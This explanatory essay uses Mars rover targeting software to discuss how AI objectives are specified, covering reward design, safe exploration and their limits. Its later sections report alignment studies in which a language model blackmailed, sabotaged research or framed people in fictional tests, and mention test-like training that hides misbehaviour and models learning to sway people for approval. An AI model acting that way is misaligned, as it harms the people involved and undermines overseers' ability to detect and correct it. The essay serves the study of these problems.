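Suppose a rover's designers tested it only on scenes with one pale rock and one dark rock, and told it to prefer pale ones. Before this instruction, the software assigns a 50% probability to scientists valuing pale rocks at 1 and dark ones at 0, and 50% to the reverse. With β at 5, the instruction raises the probability that scientists prefer pale rocks to e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%.

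On Mars, the rover then finds a green, glassy rock, a type the designers never considered. The software starts with a 50% chance that such a rock is worth 3 and a 50% chance that it is worth nothing. The designers' instruction doesn't change these odds, because no test scene contained a glassy rock, so both possibilities would have led to the same behaviour there. Even if the target signature gives glassy rocks a score of 0, that score is not evidence that scientists find them worthless.

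| Rock | Stated score | Expected value | Value in the worst likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Dark | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Glassy | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

In this example, "likely" excludes the 0.7% chance that scientists prefer dark rocks. A rover that follows its stated score measures the pale rock, while one that maximises expected value measures the glassy rock. The planner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used draws a sample of possible objectives and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. It would usually have the rover measure the pale rock.

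The researchers tested their approach in Lavaland, a grid world whose designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target but not for lava. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava. Their cautious planner entered lava less often than a robot that followed the stated objective literally, even when no feature identified lava. Both did worse when a classifier first assigned every square to a familiar type, partly because it could label lava as the target. A rover that sorts everything into bedrock, loose rock and soil could miss an unfamiliar rock in the same way.

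Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner also avoids potentially good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. This is a serious drawback for an explorer. Suppose the rover will make eleven stops, each with one rock of each type and time for one measurement. Measuring the pale rock at every stop has an expected total value of 10.9. If the rover instead measures a glassy rock at the first stop and scientists then tell it how valuable such rocks are, it can choose the better type at the other ten, which raises the expected total to 21.5.

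A rover's spectrum may show what a glassy rock is made of, but only people can say how much they care about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. Designers write a separate objective for each one, and the software treats them all as evidence about one underlying objective. AEGIS teams already write signatures for particular days and places, so their archive could provide similar evidence if it also recorded the terrain and the reason for each signature. Without the reasons, software might treat a temporary interest in bedrock as a lasting one.

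### Safe and unsafe curiosity

Avoiding the unfamiliar makes more sense when a rover chooses where to drive than when it chooses where to aim a laser, because the rover may not recover from a bad choice of route. Driving onto unfamiliar ground could end the mission, whereas aiming at an uninteresting rock 5 metres away wastes a few minutes and some energy.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) bases its definition of safety on this idea. Many learning algorithms assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but a real robot may break or get stuck first. The method therefore restricts exploration to plans that preserve the ability to return. Finding the best such plan is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm searches a smaller set of plans that are guaranteed to be safe.

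*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulated a rover that started near a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. The full method checked both that each step was safe and that the rover could return, and it explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. A version that checked only for a way back, and ignored safety, wrongly treated every place as reachable.

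In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) reduce the computing such methods require. Their software assumes a limit on how quickly slope can change. If one map cell has a gradient of at most 0.30 and the gradient changes by at most 0.08 per cell, the gradient three cells away is at most 0.54, just under the team's limit of 0.55, or about 29 degrees. Before adding new ground to the safe area, the software also checks that the rover can get there and back.

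On a map made from real Martian terrain, the method never broke the slope limit, while the older method broke it once. The method's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for the older one. The safety guarantee depends on the assumed limit, which a sudden cliff edge could violate. The researchers also assigned the scientific rewards at random, so the test is about where a rover can safely go and provides no evidence about what it should treat as interesting.

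Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general limit on curiosity in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent that is certain to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate has to keep trying everything. Unless it can receive nearly perfect rewards forever, it will eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. A rover doesn't need such a broad guarantee, because its designers can rule out driving off cliffs from the start.

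Their proposed alternative, Mentee, lets a mentor explore on its behalf, and is more likely to do so when the expected information gain is high. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands control to the mentor less and less often. The ground team could be a rover's mentor, but an explorer out of contact for weeks would have to wait for the team's help.

A rover can make irreversible mistakes when it drills or deletes data, as well as when it drives. Drilling can destroy the layers a scientist wanted to study, and deleting a picture is permanent even if taking it was harmless. The rover could therefore be allowed to explore freely with its camera and laser, but under much stricter limits when it drives, drills or deletes.

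### Where the analogy holds

Rovers and other AI systems have to act on criteria their designers didn't specify. For instance, the novelty scores didn't account for the chance that the laser would hit sand. Adding more examples doesn't necessarily reveal a missing criterion, because several explanations can fit the same examples.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that language models can generalize differently from the same preferences. They trained two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this training, one copy had read documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions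 on political questions. A geologist's click on an example rock is ambiguous in the same way, since the geologist could have chosen it for several reasons.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on good decisions with training that also included the reasons for them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests using fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

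The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma. This improved the test results as much as their best set of test-like cases did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The conversations went through several rewrites, and skipping the last one raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%, so the benefit depended on the quality of the explanations. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

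Other results cast doubt on whether reasons always work better than rules. Li and colleagues found that adding explanations to a short set of rules improved behaviour in new situations, but so did adding more detailed rules. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model on 230,000 documents that show fictional AIs behaving well and explain why they rejected the alternative. The training had a clear effect on questions close to the training material, but the effect did not carry over consistently to realistic conversations and tasks. The experiment used one kind of document and no separate safety training, so other versions may work better.

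These studies give explorers' science teams a reason to record why a rock mattered as well as which rock they chose. A learning system could learn something about other translucent rocks from "pale quartz can shelter microbes" that it couldn't learn from a brightness threshold. AEGIS can't use such a sentence until a person or a language model turns it into features that the rover can compute.

The analogy also holds when people disagree. Kendall's *W* and similar statistics measure how closely geologists' rankings agree, but a mission still has to decide whose preferences its software will follow. A company that writes principles for a language model has to make similar choices for a much larger and more varied group of people.

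Both kinds of system can also make their own mistakes harder to detect. Scientists often learn nothing about the rocks a rover skipped. Kutasov and colleagues warn of a related problem. Training directly on cases that resembled the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without a matching improvement on separate audits, so the test became less useful for finding problems.

### Where it breaks down

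AEGIS has far less authority than the AI agents in these dilemmas. It can aim a laser at the wrong rock, but it can't send emails, threaten an engineer or change its own instructions. Its worst mistakes usually result in a lost measurement, so its success is weak evidence that a similar objective would be safe in a system with more authority.

AEGIS also searches much less widely than an AI agent might. It chooses from objects already in a picture, whereas an agent may be able to write code or invent plans that no one has tested. The artefact example shows that a dozen candidates can be enough for extremal Goodhart, but a system that chooses from a short, fixed list cannot create new ways of getting a high score.

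People review AEGIS's results within days and can send a new signature with the next commands. After the software chose cable pulls on the Opportunity rover, the team changed its settings. Such review helps prevent repeated mistakes, but it can't recover a rock that the rover has left behind. Review is also easier when an instrument can settle the question. Spirit's team could use a spectrometer to determine whether the bright soil was silica or sulfate, but no instrument can settle a dispute about which human values an AI system should follow.

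A rover's targeting software can indirectly influence the scientists who judge it, because they form their idea of what is normal from the pictures the rover sends. A language model can influence people more directly, by changing their opinions in conversation, and may learn to do so if approval earns a reward. If the targeting software learned from the scientists' choices among the rover's pictures, its early preferences could reinforce themselves. Even without any intention to persuade or mislead, this would make the scientists' later choices weaker evidence of what they would have wanted had they seen everything.

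Evidence from explorers is therefore more useful for studying how people specify objectives than for predicting whether a capable AI system would accept correction. The difference in authority may shrink as missions travel farther. A lander on Enceladus that had to discard nearly all its raw data could make thousands of final decisions before anyone on Earth reviewed one, even if its software only ranked videos.
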